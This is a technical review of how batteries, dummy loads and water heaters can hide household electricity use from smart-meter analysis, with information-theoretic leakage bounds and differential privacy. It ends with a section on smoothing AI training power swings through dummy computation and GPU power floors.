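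Man and colleagues ran this detector on one day of data from a real home. It found the home empty from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the result was much the same after load leveling or lazy stepping. McLaughlin and colleagues had designed load leveling to hide changes over seconds and minutes, and had said that longer trends would still reveal when people were likely to be home.

Man and colleagues proposed hiding absence by making a home look occupied all the time. The battery charges while the home is empty, in patterns copied from a library of real appliance recordings, and discharges when people return. They tested a 6 kWh battery on one home for a week against four detectors. The home was actually occupied about three quarters of the time.

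| Detector | Time marked as occupied, original trace | Time marked as occupied, with battery |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 61% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 80% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69% | 88% |
| Hidden Markov model | 59% | 91% |

The controller uses thresholds to detect whether anyone is home, which helps explain why it did best against the threshold detector. The other three detectors are trained classifiers, and they still marked the home as empty for around a tenth of the week.

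The battery's capacity also limits how long it can make an empty home look occupied. A 6 kWh battery that adds 0.5 kW to the home's load by charging is full after 12 hours. If the home uses only 0.2 kW, the battery then needs 30 hours to empty again by supplying it. The battery can therefore hide an absence of a working day, but not a holiday. One family in McLaughlin and colleagues' data turned down the heating, unplugged appliances and left for spring break, and the drop is obvious in the monthly profile.

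### Choosing a battery

Load hiding is hard on batteries, because they charge and discharge constantly and spend much of their time partly full. Arzamasov and colleagues reviewed the options for homes and ruled out lead-acid batteries, the type McLaughlin and colleagues had simulated. Lead-acid batteries are cheap but last only 1,200 to 1,800 cycles, and fewer with rapid or deep discharges. Flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid, can last about 10,000 cycles, but they are bulky and return only 75% to 85% of the energy put in. Arzamasov and colleagues favoured lithium iron phosphate batteries for their high peak power and slow loss of capacity.

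A battery's power rating matters as much as its capacity, since a tumble dryer can draw 6 kW and a water heater 4.5 kW. Arzamasov and colleagues compared seven algorithm versions using the specifications of four batteries on sale around 2020. The last three columns give each rule's rank among the seven versions, where 1 is the most private.

| Battery | Capacity (kWh) | Power rating (kW) | Price | Best effort | Load leveling | Lazy stepping (random variant) |
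|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enphase AC Battery | 1.2 | 0.27 | €1,700 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Solarwatt Myreserve | 2.4 | 4 | €1,750 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Sonnen eco 8.0/4 | 4 | 2 | €7,795 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| LG RESU 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 | €6,890 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Load leveling improves steadily with capacity, which is plausible because a larger battery can hold a target for longer. Best effort ranks first only with the smallest battery, whose power of 0.27 kW is a tenth of what a kettle draws. The exact order of the rules deserves little weight, because the ranks average over 25 privacy measures and Arzamasov and Böhm later found that most of these fail basic requirements.

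The comparison also assumed that the battery acts exactly as often as the meter takes readings, which may not be true in a real home. Smart meters can also record more than power, such as distortions in the current, which can indicate the type of appliance. None of these rules is designed to hide those distortions.

### Controllers that plan and learn

All the rules so far respond to the present load. Koo, Lin and Bagchi, in *PRIVATUS*, tried to avoid this by choosing the meter reading at random before the load is known. They used dynamic programming, a planning method, to set the odds for each 15-minute interval so that the battery fills when electricity is cheap and empties when it is expensive. The load and the reading at any given moment are then statistically independent.

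In their first simulations, whenever the battery was nearly full or nearly empty, the load in one interval was very likely to reappear as the reading in the next. A nearly full battery only has room for the energy the home has just used, so the next reading has to match it. Simple mutual information would not capture this delayed leak. Koo and colleagues revised the planner to penalise getting close to either limit too early. In their simulations, the revised version preserved at least 83% of the uncertainty about the load sequence. With a 6.43 kWh battery, it also saved about $16 a month, 72% of the maximum possible.

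PRIVATUS requires the home's usage statistics in advance. The same three researchers removed that requirement in *RL-BLH*, which uses Q-learning, a method that estimates each action's future reward from experience. The controller holds the meter at one level for several readings, then picks a new level according to the battery's charge and the time of day. The resulting trace is a series of rectangular pulses, whose shape provides the privacy. The learning only cuts the bill, by over 15% with a 5 kWh battery.

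In their experiments, the pulses hid appliance signatures about as well as a flattening rule did, and hid the slow daily shape better. Adding synthetic data and reusing early data cut the learning time from about 1,500 days to 10. But when the battery may be too full to absorb another pulse, the controller must set the next one to zero, and when the battery is too empty, the controller must set it to the maximum. An observer who sees either can often guess the battery's state.

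In *Proactive Load-Shaping Strategies with Privacy-Cost Trade-offs in Residential Households*, Zhang, Sun and Mustafa (2024) used a neural network to learn the control rule and tested it against another neural network that detects appliances. The controller earns a large reward for hiding a real peak and a smaller one for creating a fake peak when the home is using little power. It loses points for letting a real peak show or for adding no fake peak during a period of low use. It is also rewarded for keeping costs low and ending the day with a well-charged battery. The simulated battery held only 1.5 kWh but could deliver 5 kW, enough to cover a kettle.

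The detector's score for the kettle, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.64 on the original trace to 0.03. An earlier learned controller, which minimised mutual information, only reduced it to 0.37. For the toaster, the score fell from 0.27 to 0.04, but the detector was already poor at finding the toaster on the original trace.

These results show that fake peaks can fool a detector trained only on unmasked data, in this case ten days of it. The controller was trained 1,500 times on a single day's data from one British home, and the test appears to have used that same day. A fairer test would run the controller on days outside its training data, against a detector trained on masked traces.

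The reported 42% cut in household electricity costs also needs correcting, because it compares the net daily cost of running the battery under the two learned controllers (about 7 pence against 12) and excludes the rest of the household's bill.

### What the utility loses

Utilities use detailed meter readings to forecast demand and detect fraud. A battery makes a home harder to profile, and an odd pattern in the home's readings may come from the battery's controller rather than a fault or theft. Arzamasov and colleagues also warn that if many homes hid their loads, a region's total consumption could change unpredictably, which might affect electricity prices.

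When a battery flattens the load, the meter still records every kilowatt-hour correctly. McLaughlin and colleagues required this of their design because altered data would cause errors in billing and grid control. A utility can therefore still compare the energy it sends down a line with the total on its customers' meters, and notice if some is missing. But it can no longer recognise a suspicious pattern in a single home.

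Arzamasov and colleagues note that random charging may make load forecasts less accurate, while load leveling improves them. This makes sense, since a home that stays at its target load for hours is easy to predict.

It is also unclear how much household detail the utility needs. According to Sultan (2018), in *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid*, the utility must identify the customer for billing but can use monthly totals, while running the grid requires frequent readings but usually no names. *Privacy vs. NILM* lists two ways to supply such readings. A third party can separate them from customers' identities, or the system can add up the readings of neighbouring homes. Either would preserve the information about the grid, but households would have to trust someone else with their data, which they don't have to do with a battery.

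The conflict is harder to avoid when a utility pays customers to cut their consumption at short notice. Sultan points out that these schemes need frequent readings that are tied to a customer. A battery used to hide the load also has less capacity left for responding to prices.

Batteries can also create new peaks in demand. Controllers designed to save money charge the battery when electricity is cheap. If 1,000 homes each start charging at 2 kW when the cheap rate begins, demand jumps by 2 MW. Load leveling has a related problem, because low recovery draws heavily from the grid just after a period of high use, which for many homes is the evening.

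Flattening each home's load should also flatten the total. Sun and colleagues simulated three homes whose combined peak was 6.5 times their average load. With 5 kWh batteries the ratio fell to 3.3, with 10 kWh batteries to 2.5, and with 5 kWh batteries plus electric cars to 2.3. But they gave their controller each home's load a day in advance and set it to keep every reading close to the daily average. Control rules that only react to the load as it changes, or that mainly follow prices, could do considerably worse.

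## The least information a battery of a given size must leak

Tests of best effort, load leveling and the learned controllers show how much information each rule leaks, but they can't show whether a better rule exists. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, Li, Khisti and Mahajan found the rule that leaks the least for a simplified home with a battery of a given capacity, and how much information it still leaks.

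In their model, energy comes in whole units and the meter takes one reading per step. During step $t$ the home uses $X_t$ units and the meter records $Y_t$. The battery starts the step with $S_t$ units, holds at most $B$ and loses nothing, so the storage equation simplifies to

$$S_{t+1}=S_t+Y_t-X_t,\qquad 0\le S_t\le B$$

The controller sees the load before it sets the reading. It has to serve the load in full and may not overfill the battery, but within those limits it can choose at random. The best rule is the one with the lowest long-run leakage rate,

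$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\, I(X^n,S_1;Y^n)$$

where $X^n$ and $Y^n$ are the complete sequences of $n$ loads and $n$ readings. Because it compares whole sequences, this measure includes the delayed leaks that simple mutual information misses.

### Why the stored level has to stay hidden

In the smallest case, the battery holds one unit and the home uses either 0 or 1 unit per reading, with equal probability. Without the battery, each reading leaks 1 bit.

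Now suppose the controller draws a unit whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full. Each reading then depends only on the stored level and is independent of what the home is using at that moment, but the trace still reveals the entire load, one reading late. If the home uses a unit, the battery ends the step empty and the next reading is 1; if it uses nothing, the battery ends full and the next reading is 0.

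This is because anyone who knows the stored level before and after a reading can use the balance equation to calculate the load exactly. A good rule therefore has to keep the observer uncertain about both the level and the load. The level also links one step to the next, because a choice that leaks little now may leave the battery full or empty, with no choice a few steps later.

### Planning around what the observer believes

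Li, Khisti and Mahajan first solved the problem for Markov loads, in which the odds for the next load depend only on the current one. A fridge that is running now, for example, will probably still be running at the next reading. Their solution uses dynamic programming, as PRIVATUS does, and weighs each choice by its immediate cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows:

1. Work out what the observer believes, meaning the probability of each combination of load and stored level, given all past readings. The controller can do this because it knows the readings and its own rule.
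2. Choose a table of odds that gives, for each combination of load and level, the probability of each permitted reading.
3. Calculate how much information the next reading will carry about the load and the level if the controller uses that table.
4. Update the observer's belief for each reading that could result, and add the leakage expected from there on.
5. Pick the table with the smallest total.

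The controller can ignore all earlier loads and battery levels without leaking more information. If it used them, the readings could reveal the past as well as the present. The method also covers loads that depend on several earlier loads, by treating the last several loads as a single state. But beliefs vary continuously, so a computer can only solve the program approximately.

### One formula for independent loads

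If each load is independent of the earlier ones, the whole program reduces to a single minimisation:

$$J^*=\min_{P_S} I(S-X;X)=\min_{P_S}\,\{H(S-X)-H(S)\}$$

Here $S$ is a random battery level, independent of the load $X$, and the minimum is over all probability distributions of $S$ between 0 and $B$. The difference $S-X$ is the energy left in the battery after it has served the load and before any energy comes in through the meter. A negative value means a shortfall. When $S$ is hard to predict, $S-X$ reveals little about the load.

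If the remainder is $w$, the best rule draws $y$ units with probability

$$P(y\mid w)=\frac{P_X(y)\,P_S(w+y)}{P(S-X=w)}$$

Under this rule, the observer learns nothing about the current battery level from the readings. The readings are also independent of one another and occur with the same frequencies as the loads. The best trace therefore looks like a different day in the same home, not a flat line. It never exceeds the home's maximum load, because a higher reading would suggest that the battery was low and demand was high.

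Even a battery too small to cover one peak reading can hide most of the load. In one of the paper's examples, a home has six devices, each of which is on half the time and uses one unit per reading when on. The entropy of this load is about 2.33 bits per reading. A battery of five units cuts the leakage to 0.46 bits, and a battery of six units cuts it to 0.38.

### Batteries that hold one or two units

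The formula is easy to check by hand when the load is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose first that every battery level from 0 to $B$ is equally likely, so that $H(S)=\log_2(B+1)$. The remainder $S-X$ can take $B+2$ values. The two extremes, $-1$ and $B$, each have probability $1/(2(B+1))$, and the values in between each have probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the same as splitting one of $B+1$ equal shares in half, which adds $1/(B+1)$ bits of entropy. The leakage is therefore

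$$H(S-X)-H(S)=\frac{1}{B+1}\ \text{bits per reading}$$

For a one-unit battery, the leak is 0.5 bits, and no other distribution leaks less. The corresponding rule tosses a coin whenever the battery allows both readings. The reading is forced when the battery is empty and the home uses a unit, or when the battery is full and the home uses nothing. These two cases make up half of all steps. A reading carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and the coin tosses supply half of it, so the other half bit is information about the load and the battery level. Earlier researchers had found the 0.5 bits for this rule numerically, and Li, Khisti and Mahajan proved that it is the minimum.

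With a two-unit battery, a controller that flips a fair coin leaks 0.333 bits, and a biased coin reduces this to 0.306 bits. Leakage is lowest when the battery is half full 44.7% of the time, empty 27.6% and full 27.6%. The controller achieves this by drawing a unit with probability 62% if serving the load has left the battery empty, and 38% if one unit remains.

For any capacity, setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

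$$J^*=-\log_2\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{B+3}\right)$$

| Capacity $B$ (units) | Fair coin (bits per reading) | Best rule (bits per reading) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.306 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.014 |

A fair coin is good enough for a tiny battery but wastes much of a large one, because it lets the battery become empty or full too often. For large batteries, doubling the capacity halves the fair coin's leakage but cuts the best rule's leakage almost to a quarter. Li, Khisti and Mahajan left open which of these rates holds for a load spread evenly between zero and a maximum. They showed that leakage inversely proportional to capacity is achievable, but their lower bound is inversely proportional to the square of capacity. The exact result for the 0-or-1 load suggests that the inverse-square rate is right.

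### A guarantee for any load

Real loads are neither independent nor as simple as a coin toss. In *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel*, Arrieta and Esnaola (2017) looked for a guarantee that holds for any load pattern.

The trapdoor channel, a textbook model in information theory, is a box that holds a fixed number of balls, each red or blue. At each step, one ball goes in and one comes out. Suppose a blue ball goes in when the home uses a unit of energy, and a blue ball comes out when the meter records one. The number of red balls in the box then follows the same equation as the battery's stored energy. Information theorists had already worked out how an adversary who picks the outgoing balls can best garble a message, and the same strategy works for a battery.

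Let $\alpha$ be the largest load possible in one reading. The controller divides time into blocks of

$$\ell=\left\lfloor\frac{B+1}{\alpha}\right\rfloor$$

readings and forecasts, at the start of each block, whether the stored energy will last to the end of it. If it will, the meter shows zero for the whole block. If it won't, the meter shows $\alpha$ for the whole block. The battery can't overflow in the second case: the forecast shortfall is at least one unit, so after adding $\ell\alpha$ units the battery holds at most $\ell\alpha-1$, which is no more than $B$.

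Each block of the trace reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the leakage is at most $1/\ell$ bits per reading. With a two-unit battery and a load of 0 or 1, the meter shows runs of three equal readings and leaks at most 0.333 bits per reading. This bound holds for every load and is only slightly worse than the 0.306 bits for coin-toss loads. However, the method needs the forecast, which the coin-based rules don't.

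Some loads leak this much under any rule. *Universal Mutual Information Privacy Guarantees for Smart Meters* shows that, if the battery starts at a known level, two loads can produce the same trace if and only if their running energy totals never differ by more than the battery's capacity. If a home stays either completely off or at full power for long stretches, the observer can tell which happened once a stretch at full power would use more energy than the battery can hold, because no trace fits both possibilities.

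The same number of leaked bits can therefore be a very different share of a load's entropy. With a one-unit battery, a load that changes at random at every reading has 1 bit of entropy per reading and leaks half of it. A load that changes at random only at every second reading has half a bit of entropy per reading and leaks all of it.

Arrieta and Esnaola also showed that the guarantee improves if the home's average consumption is known and far from half its peak. Over a long period, the bound is multiplied by $H_2(\mu/\alpha)$, where $\mu$ is the average load per reading, $\alpha$ is the peak load, and $H_2(p)$ is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. For a home that averages 10% of its peak, this factor is 0.47.

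In a worked example from the later paper, a home has a 4.2 kWh battery, a maximum load of 4.2 kW and a meter that reports every half hour. The blocks last 90 minutes and the bound is a third of a bit per reading, or 16 bits a day, so the meter can show at most 65,536 different daily traces. However, the example uses energy units of 2.1 kWh, so the home uses either nothing or the maximum in each half hour. With finer units, the blocks shrink to an hour and the bound rises to 24 bits a day. Reading the meter more often barely changes the daily bound, which depends on how long the maximum load takes to drain the battery.

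### How well the assumptions hold

The formula for independent loads holds only if the controller knows the load's statistics and those statistics stay the same. Giaconi and colleagues think the first condition is reasonable if the controller can watch the load for long enough. The second is false for a home, which uses power differently at 3 a.m. and 7 p.m. In *On Privacy in Smart Metering Systems with Periodically Time-Varying Input Distribution*, Liu, Khisti and Mahajan tested a mild case, in which the load is 1 with probability 30% at odd readings and 70% at even ones. With a one-unit battery, the best rule they found leaks 0.439 bits per reading, and no rule can leak less than 0.435. The gap narrows with larger batteries. So changing statistics do little harm in this case, provided the controller knows how they change.

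As in the two-way test of Li, Oechtering and Gündüz, the observer knows the load's statistics and the controller's rule, so only the coin tosses have to stay secret. But the observer must have no second source of information, because someone who could also read the battery's charge, say through the manufacturer's app, could calculate the load exactly from the balance equation.

Perfect storage is a less safe assumption. In *Privacy-preserving smart meter control strategy including energy storage losses*, Avula, Oechtering and Månsson (2018) simulated a 1.2 kWh lithium-ion battery with self-discharge, internal resistance and a 5% loss in each power conversion. Its controller had to hide a kettle between 8 and 9 a.m., and chose its action a minute ahead. It made the kettle much harder for an appliance detector to find, but lost energy in doing so. It also tended to leave the battery full at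 the end of the hour, although its objective didn't include this, and it hid the kettle less well when the battery started full than when it started at 25–50%. The controller worked in steps of 500 W, so differences smaller than a step still showed as small peaks, which a precise meter would pick up.

The losses need not be large. Under the fair-coin rule with a one-unit battery, about a quarter of the home's energy passes through the battery. If the battery returns 90% of that energy, the home uses 2–3% more electricity.

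A controller that responds to prices departs from the best rule, because charging at the cheapest times makes the trace more predictable and ties it to the battery's level. In the 4.2 kWh example, with a British two-rate tariff, the guarantee weakens from 0.33 to 0.40 bits per reading if the household insists on the lowest possible bill. Prices are easy to add to the dynamic program, but the short formula may then no longer hold. Giaconi and colleagues describe an approach that keeps the battery near half charge, so that the reading can follow the price without depending on the load.

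Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2017), in *Optimal Demand-Side Management for Joint Privacy-Cost Optimization with Energy Storage*, balanced cost against a simpler measure of privacy, the squared distance between the trace and a target load. A target that steps up and down with the tariff gives a better balance than a constant one. But, as they acknowledged in their later survey, those steps leak information that the squared distance doesn't fully capture.

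The model also assumes that the home wastes no energy and generates none of its own. Tan, Gündüz and Poor (2013), in *Increasing Smart Meter Privacy Through Energy Harvesting and Storage Devices*, found that a home can leak less information if it wastes some grid energy. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (2017) gives exact formulas for the minimum leakage from a home with a renewable supply, but only if the home has no battery or an infinitely large one.

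A more basic objection is that mutual information may be the wrong target. Zhang and Mustafa (2026), in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, argue that it doesn't match what appliance detectors are built to infer, and that a learning controller can't easily trace a leak to the actions that caused it. Their controller charges and discharges the battery in patterns copied from real appliances. Across six detectors not used in training, it reduced the average detection score by about 80% on each of two datasets.

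Even a small leak can matter, because those few bits might be the ones that reveal the appliance someone wants to hide. But a low leakage rate limits every detector, including future ones, whereas Zhang and Mustafa's results cover six detectors. Their argument depends on the masked trace looking unlike the data a detector learned from, so retraining on masked traces could weaken the defence.

### Loads that repeat exactly

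Li, Khisti and Mahajan leave the predictable, periodic part of the load out of their model because, they say, it doesn't affect privacy. That is correct by their measure, which assumes the observer already knows the load's statistics. The observer learns nothing new from a load that repeats exactly, so its leakage rate is zero even without a battery. A training run that repeated perfectly would also have a leakage rate of zero, but its one-second cycle would still make it obvious. For such a load, it is more useful to ask whether a store can remove the cycle from the trace.

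It can, and the store doesn't have to be large. The example facility draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds. To hold the meter at the mean of 91 MW, a store has to supply

$$9\ \text{MW}\times 0.7\ \text{s}=6.3\ \text{MJ}$$

in the first part of each cycle, and it gets back

$$21\ \text{MW}\times 0.3\ \text{s}=6.3\ \text{MJ}$$

in the second. Every cycle ends where it began, so a lossless store of 6.3 MJ (1.75 kWh) can keep the trace flat for as long as the run lasts, if it can charge at 21 MW. The condition on running totals leads to the same conclusion: the totals for this load and for a constant 91 MW never differ by more than 6.3 MJ, so both can produce the same trace.

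A random load is different because its surpluses and deficits don't cancel at regular intervals. Suppose a home uses 0 or 1 unit at random between readings, and a battery keeps the metered use at half a unit for as long as it can. The stored energy then rises or falls by half a unit at each reading, like a random walk. Starting half full, a battery of capacity $B$ takes $B^2$ readings on average to become completely full or empty, so a ten-unit battery lasts an average of 100 readings. If the load simply alternated between 0 and 1, half a unit of storage could keep the metered use constant indefinitely.

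The load itself has to repeat, not just its odds. The odds of the load Liu and colleagues studied alternate perfectly between 30% and 70%, but each value is still random, and the load leaks about as much as one with constant odds of 30%.

Real training lies between the two extremes, though much closer to the periodic one. In Ko and Zhu's model, power in the high phase varies by 2–5%. If it varied by 3% from cycle to cycle at the example facility, each cycle would leave the store about 2.1 MJ above or below its starting level. These errors add up like a random walk, to about 6.6 MJ over ten seconds or 126 MJ (35 kWh) over an hour. The controller can cancel them by slowly raising or lowering the meter level. On a 91 MW trace, the corrections are about 0.7 MW if the store has room for ten seconds of drift, and about 0.035 MW if it has room for an hour.

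## Dummy loads and deliberate noise

A store can hold the example facility's meter at 91 MW, the average of its training load. An operator with only a dummy load would have to hold it at 100 MW, because a dummy load can raise the reading but never lower it. The desired trace $Y_t$ must lie at or above the load $X_t$ at every moment, and the price is

$$\text{wasted energy}=\sum_t (Y_t-X_t)\,\Delta t,\qquad Y_t\ge X_t$$

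On a graph of power against time, the wasted energy is the area between the real load and the masked trace. The lowest possible flat trace is level with the load's highest peak, so flattening wastes more energy the further the load usually is below that peak.

Flattening a home's demand with a dummy load is expensive. The average US home uses about 24 kWh a day, or 1 kW on average. If its peak is 3 kW, holding demand at that level wastes 48 kWh a day, which triples the electricity bill and adds about $2,100 a year at 12 cents per kWh. Even so, Chen, Irwin and colleagues (2014), in *Combined Heat and Privacy*, considered wasting energy this way competitive with batteries. They put the cost of a lead-acid battery at $118 a year for each kWh of capacity, so $2,100 a year would pay for about 18 kWh.

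A lower target uses much less energy, but peaks above it stay visible. In the home studied, using a dummy load to keep consumption from falling below about 1 kW took less than 5% extra energy and cut the number of exposed readings by more than a quarter.

### Hiding a home behind its hot water

A dummy load doesn't waste energy if the home needs that energy anyway. An electric water heater has to use a certain amount each day, but the household rarely cares when, so a controller can use it as a dummy load. Chen and colleagues give the example of a 4.5 kW heater that runs three hours a day. It uses 13.5 kWh, more than twice the capacity of McLaughlin and colleagues' battery.

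In *Load Hiding of Household's Power Demand*, Egarter, Prokop and Elmenreich (2014) called this load-based load hiding and compared it with a battery. They simulated a 1.6 kW boiler whose power varied at random, with an average that also changed at random at least once an hour. The controller measured only the boiler's consumption, not the rest of the home's, and corrected it if it deviated more than 0.5 kWh from the daily plan. The battery followed a lazy stepping rule, and its capacity ranged up to 7.2 kWh.

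Both methods masked 14 days of second-by-second data from seven appliances in the home of a retired couple. The table shows how often an appliance detector was right about whether each appliance was on.

| Appliance | Original trace | Always guessing "off" | Largest battery | Boiler using 10 kWh a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Coffee machine | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
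| Dishwasher | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fridge | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Kettle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Washing machine | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both methods brought the average down to 0.75, the score for guessing that everything is always off. With the boiler, every appliance's score was within 0.01 of what that guess would get. With the battery, the detector still found the coffee machine, vacuum cleaner and washing machine about as well as before, and the average fell only because the detector did so badly on the TV and the fridge. The TV's score of 0.07 doesn't show that the battery hid it, because someone who reversed each of the detector's on-or-off answers would be right 93% of the time.

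Egarter and colleagues concluded that hiding powerful appliances would take a very expensive battery. But their largest battery could deliver 2.16 kW, more than any of the seven appliances draws, so a low power rating can't fully explain why powerful appliances were hard to hide. The boiler also needed to use a lot of energy to hide appliances. When the boiler used 2.5 kWh a day, the detector still scored 0.98 on both the coffee machine and the vacuum cleaner.

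The boiler's advantage is its lower cost. Egarter and colleagues estimated that the controls would cost less than €200 if the home already has a suitable boiler, compared with €1,000 to €1,500 for a system with a 1.2 kWh battery. *Privacy vs. NILM*, the group's own summary, says residents should lose no comfort, but the simulation ignored water temperature and when people use hot water. The summary also acknowledges that the method makes demand less predictable for grid operators.

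Chen and colleagues used a water heater to hide whether anyone is home. Their controller fills in some of the low readings and, while the home is empty, replays power patterns recorded there earlier. They preferred replays to random noise because an observer might recognise random bursts as artificial. The controller chooses patterns typical of the time of day and varies each by up to 5%, so that exact repeats don't stand out.

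In a simulated summer week with a 50-gallon (189-litre) tank, a threshold detector's score fell from 0.44 to 0.045, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a single day of data from the same home, load leveling with a 6 kWh battery lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.74. Chen and colleagues left more advanced detectors to future work.

Like a battery, the heater can store only so much energy. Once the whole tank is hot, the heater has to stop, and the meter shows the low consumption of an empty home. This happened a few times during the simulated week and would be hard to avoid during a holiday, when nobody is using hot water. The method also requires electric water heating, which only 38% of US homes had at the time.

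### Random noise with a guarantee

Neither of these heater controls has a formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy provides one, usually by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has long tails on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest change that must be hidden, divided by $\varepsilon$. To hide a 1 MW job in each reading at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the example facility needs a scale of 10 MW.

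Half of this noise is negative, and a dummy load can't produce negative power. The operator could run the dummy load at a constant base level and vary it up and down from there. With a base of 50 MW, the dummy load would need to go below zero in only about one reading in 300. But hiding a single 1 MW job this way wastes 50 MW around the clock, as much as the site's entire inference load uses on average.

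A battery can supply both positive and negative noise with little waste. In *Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging*, Backes and Meiser (2012) designed a method that recharges the battery along the way and accounts for its limited capacity and power. In *Toward Practical Differential Privacy in Smart Grid with Capacity-Limited Rechargeable Batteries*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2015) objected that the earlier work showed only that these limits might do little harm in some cases.

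Their objection starts with the battery's power rating. Suppose a home uses between 0 and 6 kW, and its battery can charge at 1 kW and discharge at 7 kW. When the home uses nothing, the meter can show anything from −7 to 1 kW, where a negative reading means the home is exporting power. At full load, it can show −1 to 7 kW. A reading of 3 kW therefore proves that something is on, which differential privacy is supposed to prevent. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by confining all readings to the range that is possible at every load, here −1 to 1 kW.

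A battery's limited capacity is harder to handle, because the range of possible readings changes with its charge. Zhang and colleagues settled for a guarantee that holds only part of the time, and shifted the noise to keep the battery from getting too full or too empty. With a 100 kWh battery, the guarantee held 92%, 62% and 91% of the time in three homes. With an earlier method, it held less than 50% of the time in each.

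Even these figures look optimistic for long-term use. The example above closely follows the settings in the tests, and over such a narrow range the noise is spread almost evenly. The readings would average about zero, so the battery would have to supply nearly everything the home uses. For a home that averages 1 kW, 100 kWh would last about four days.

### Filling the dips in a training run

Training suits a dummy load better than a home does, because its power stays near the peak most of the time. To hold the example facility at 100 MW, the operator adds 30 MW for 0.3 seconds of each one-second cycle. The average waste is

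$$30\ \text{MW}\times 0.3=9\ \text{MW},\qquad \frac{9}{91}=9.9\%$$

of training's energy. In general, if power drops by a fraction $d$ of its peak for a share $s$ of the time, filling the dips takes $ds/(1-ds)$ more energy. For the range of cycles in Ko and Zhu's model, that is between 6% and 16%.

Filling deeper dips wastes much more power. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report that the power of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, falls by 80% almost instantly when it starts communicating. If the example facility's power fell to 20 MW in each dip, its load would average 76 MW. Filling the dips would waste an average of 24 MW, or about 32% of that load.

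While training its Llama 3 models, Meta found that tens of thousands of chips could change their power draw at the same time, for example while waiting for a checkpoint, making the site's consumption jump by tens of megawatts (Llama 3 paper, quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Meta's engineers responded with a software setting named "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", which generates dummy computation to smooth the power draw.

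Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that such dummy work would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt-scale site. This is plausible, since ten example facilities would together waste 90 MW, or about 790 GWh a year, which would cost $39 million at an assumed $50 per MWh.

Firefly, the software that Choukse and colleagues built at Microsoft, has to detect each dip quickly enough to fill it. It checks the chip's activity every millisecond and starts matrix multiplications when activity drops. It can't use the start of communication between chips as its trigger, because power falls when the last computations finish, which may be at a different moment. The activity counters don't distinguish real work from dummy work, so Firefly has to pause the multiplications regularly to check whether training has resumed.

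Firefly could raise a chip's power to its full rating and slowed training by less than 5%. Any slowdown increases energy use. If the example facility ran at a flat 100 MW and took 5% longer, the same training would use about 15% more energy than without masking. Firefly also occupied many processor cores, and a fault in the dummy program could crash the training job.

According to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, even a 5% slowdown is too much for a run lasting hundreds of days. Its alternative sends tiny test tasks to the chip and times them. Dummy work starts when the tasks come back quickly, which indicates that the chip is idle, and stops when they have to queue. The software reacts within about 5 milliseconds. Oracle describes the resulting slowdown as minimal but gives no figure, and its published demonstration used a synthetic workload.

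When a power limit slows one chip, the others in the job have to wait for it, and their power falls too. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect at a Meta site with 83,000 chips. Dummy work that stops too late on one chip could also make the others wait, creating a new dip in the power trace.

### Power floors and burn modes

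Chip makers can avoid much of this delay by building the dummy load into the hardware. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a programmable power floor, and Choukse and colleagues simulated its effect on the power trace of a real training job. A floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

Even a floor that high doesn't flatten the trace. The floor can't exceed 90% of rated power, and chips can briefly exceed their rating by 10%, so power can still vary by at least 20% of the rating. If the example facility as a whole had a 90 MW floor, its load would alternate between 100 and 90 MW. This would waste 6 MW on average, or 6.6%, and leave a third of the original swing. The simulated job used more extra energy than this, probably because its dips were deeper.

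The feature also wears out, and a counter built into the chips tracks its remaining life. Choukse and colleagues call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years of service, while Oracle puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Hiding a training cycle would require using the floor continuously.

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a burn mode for longer interruptions in the following generation. When work stops, the chip keeps drawing constant power while it waits for the job to resume. If the job resumes, the burning stops at once. Otherwise, the chip reduces its power slowly enough for the grid to follow. A power cap limits the rise at the start of a run, and capacitors handle the rapid swings during the run.

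A gradual shutdown wastes little energy if it happens rarely. Jensen and colleagues note that fast gas turbines can change their output by 10 to 20 MW a minute. At 10 MW a minute, the example facility would take ten minutes to go from 100 MW to almost nothing, wasting about 8.3 MWh, or 0.4% of a day's training energy. But hiding a one-hour stoppage completely would require drawing 100 MW for the whole hour.

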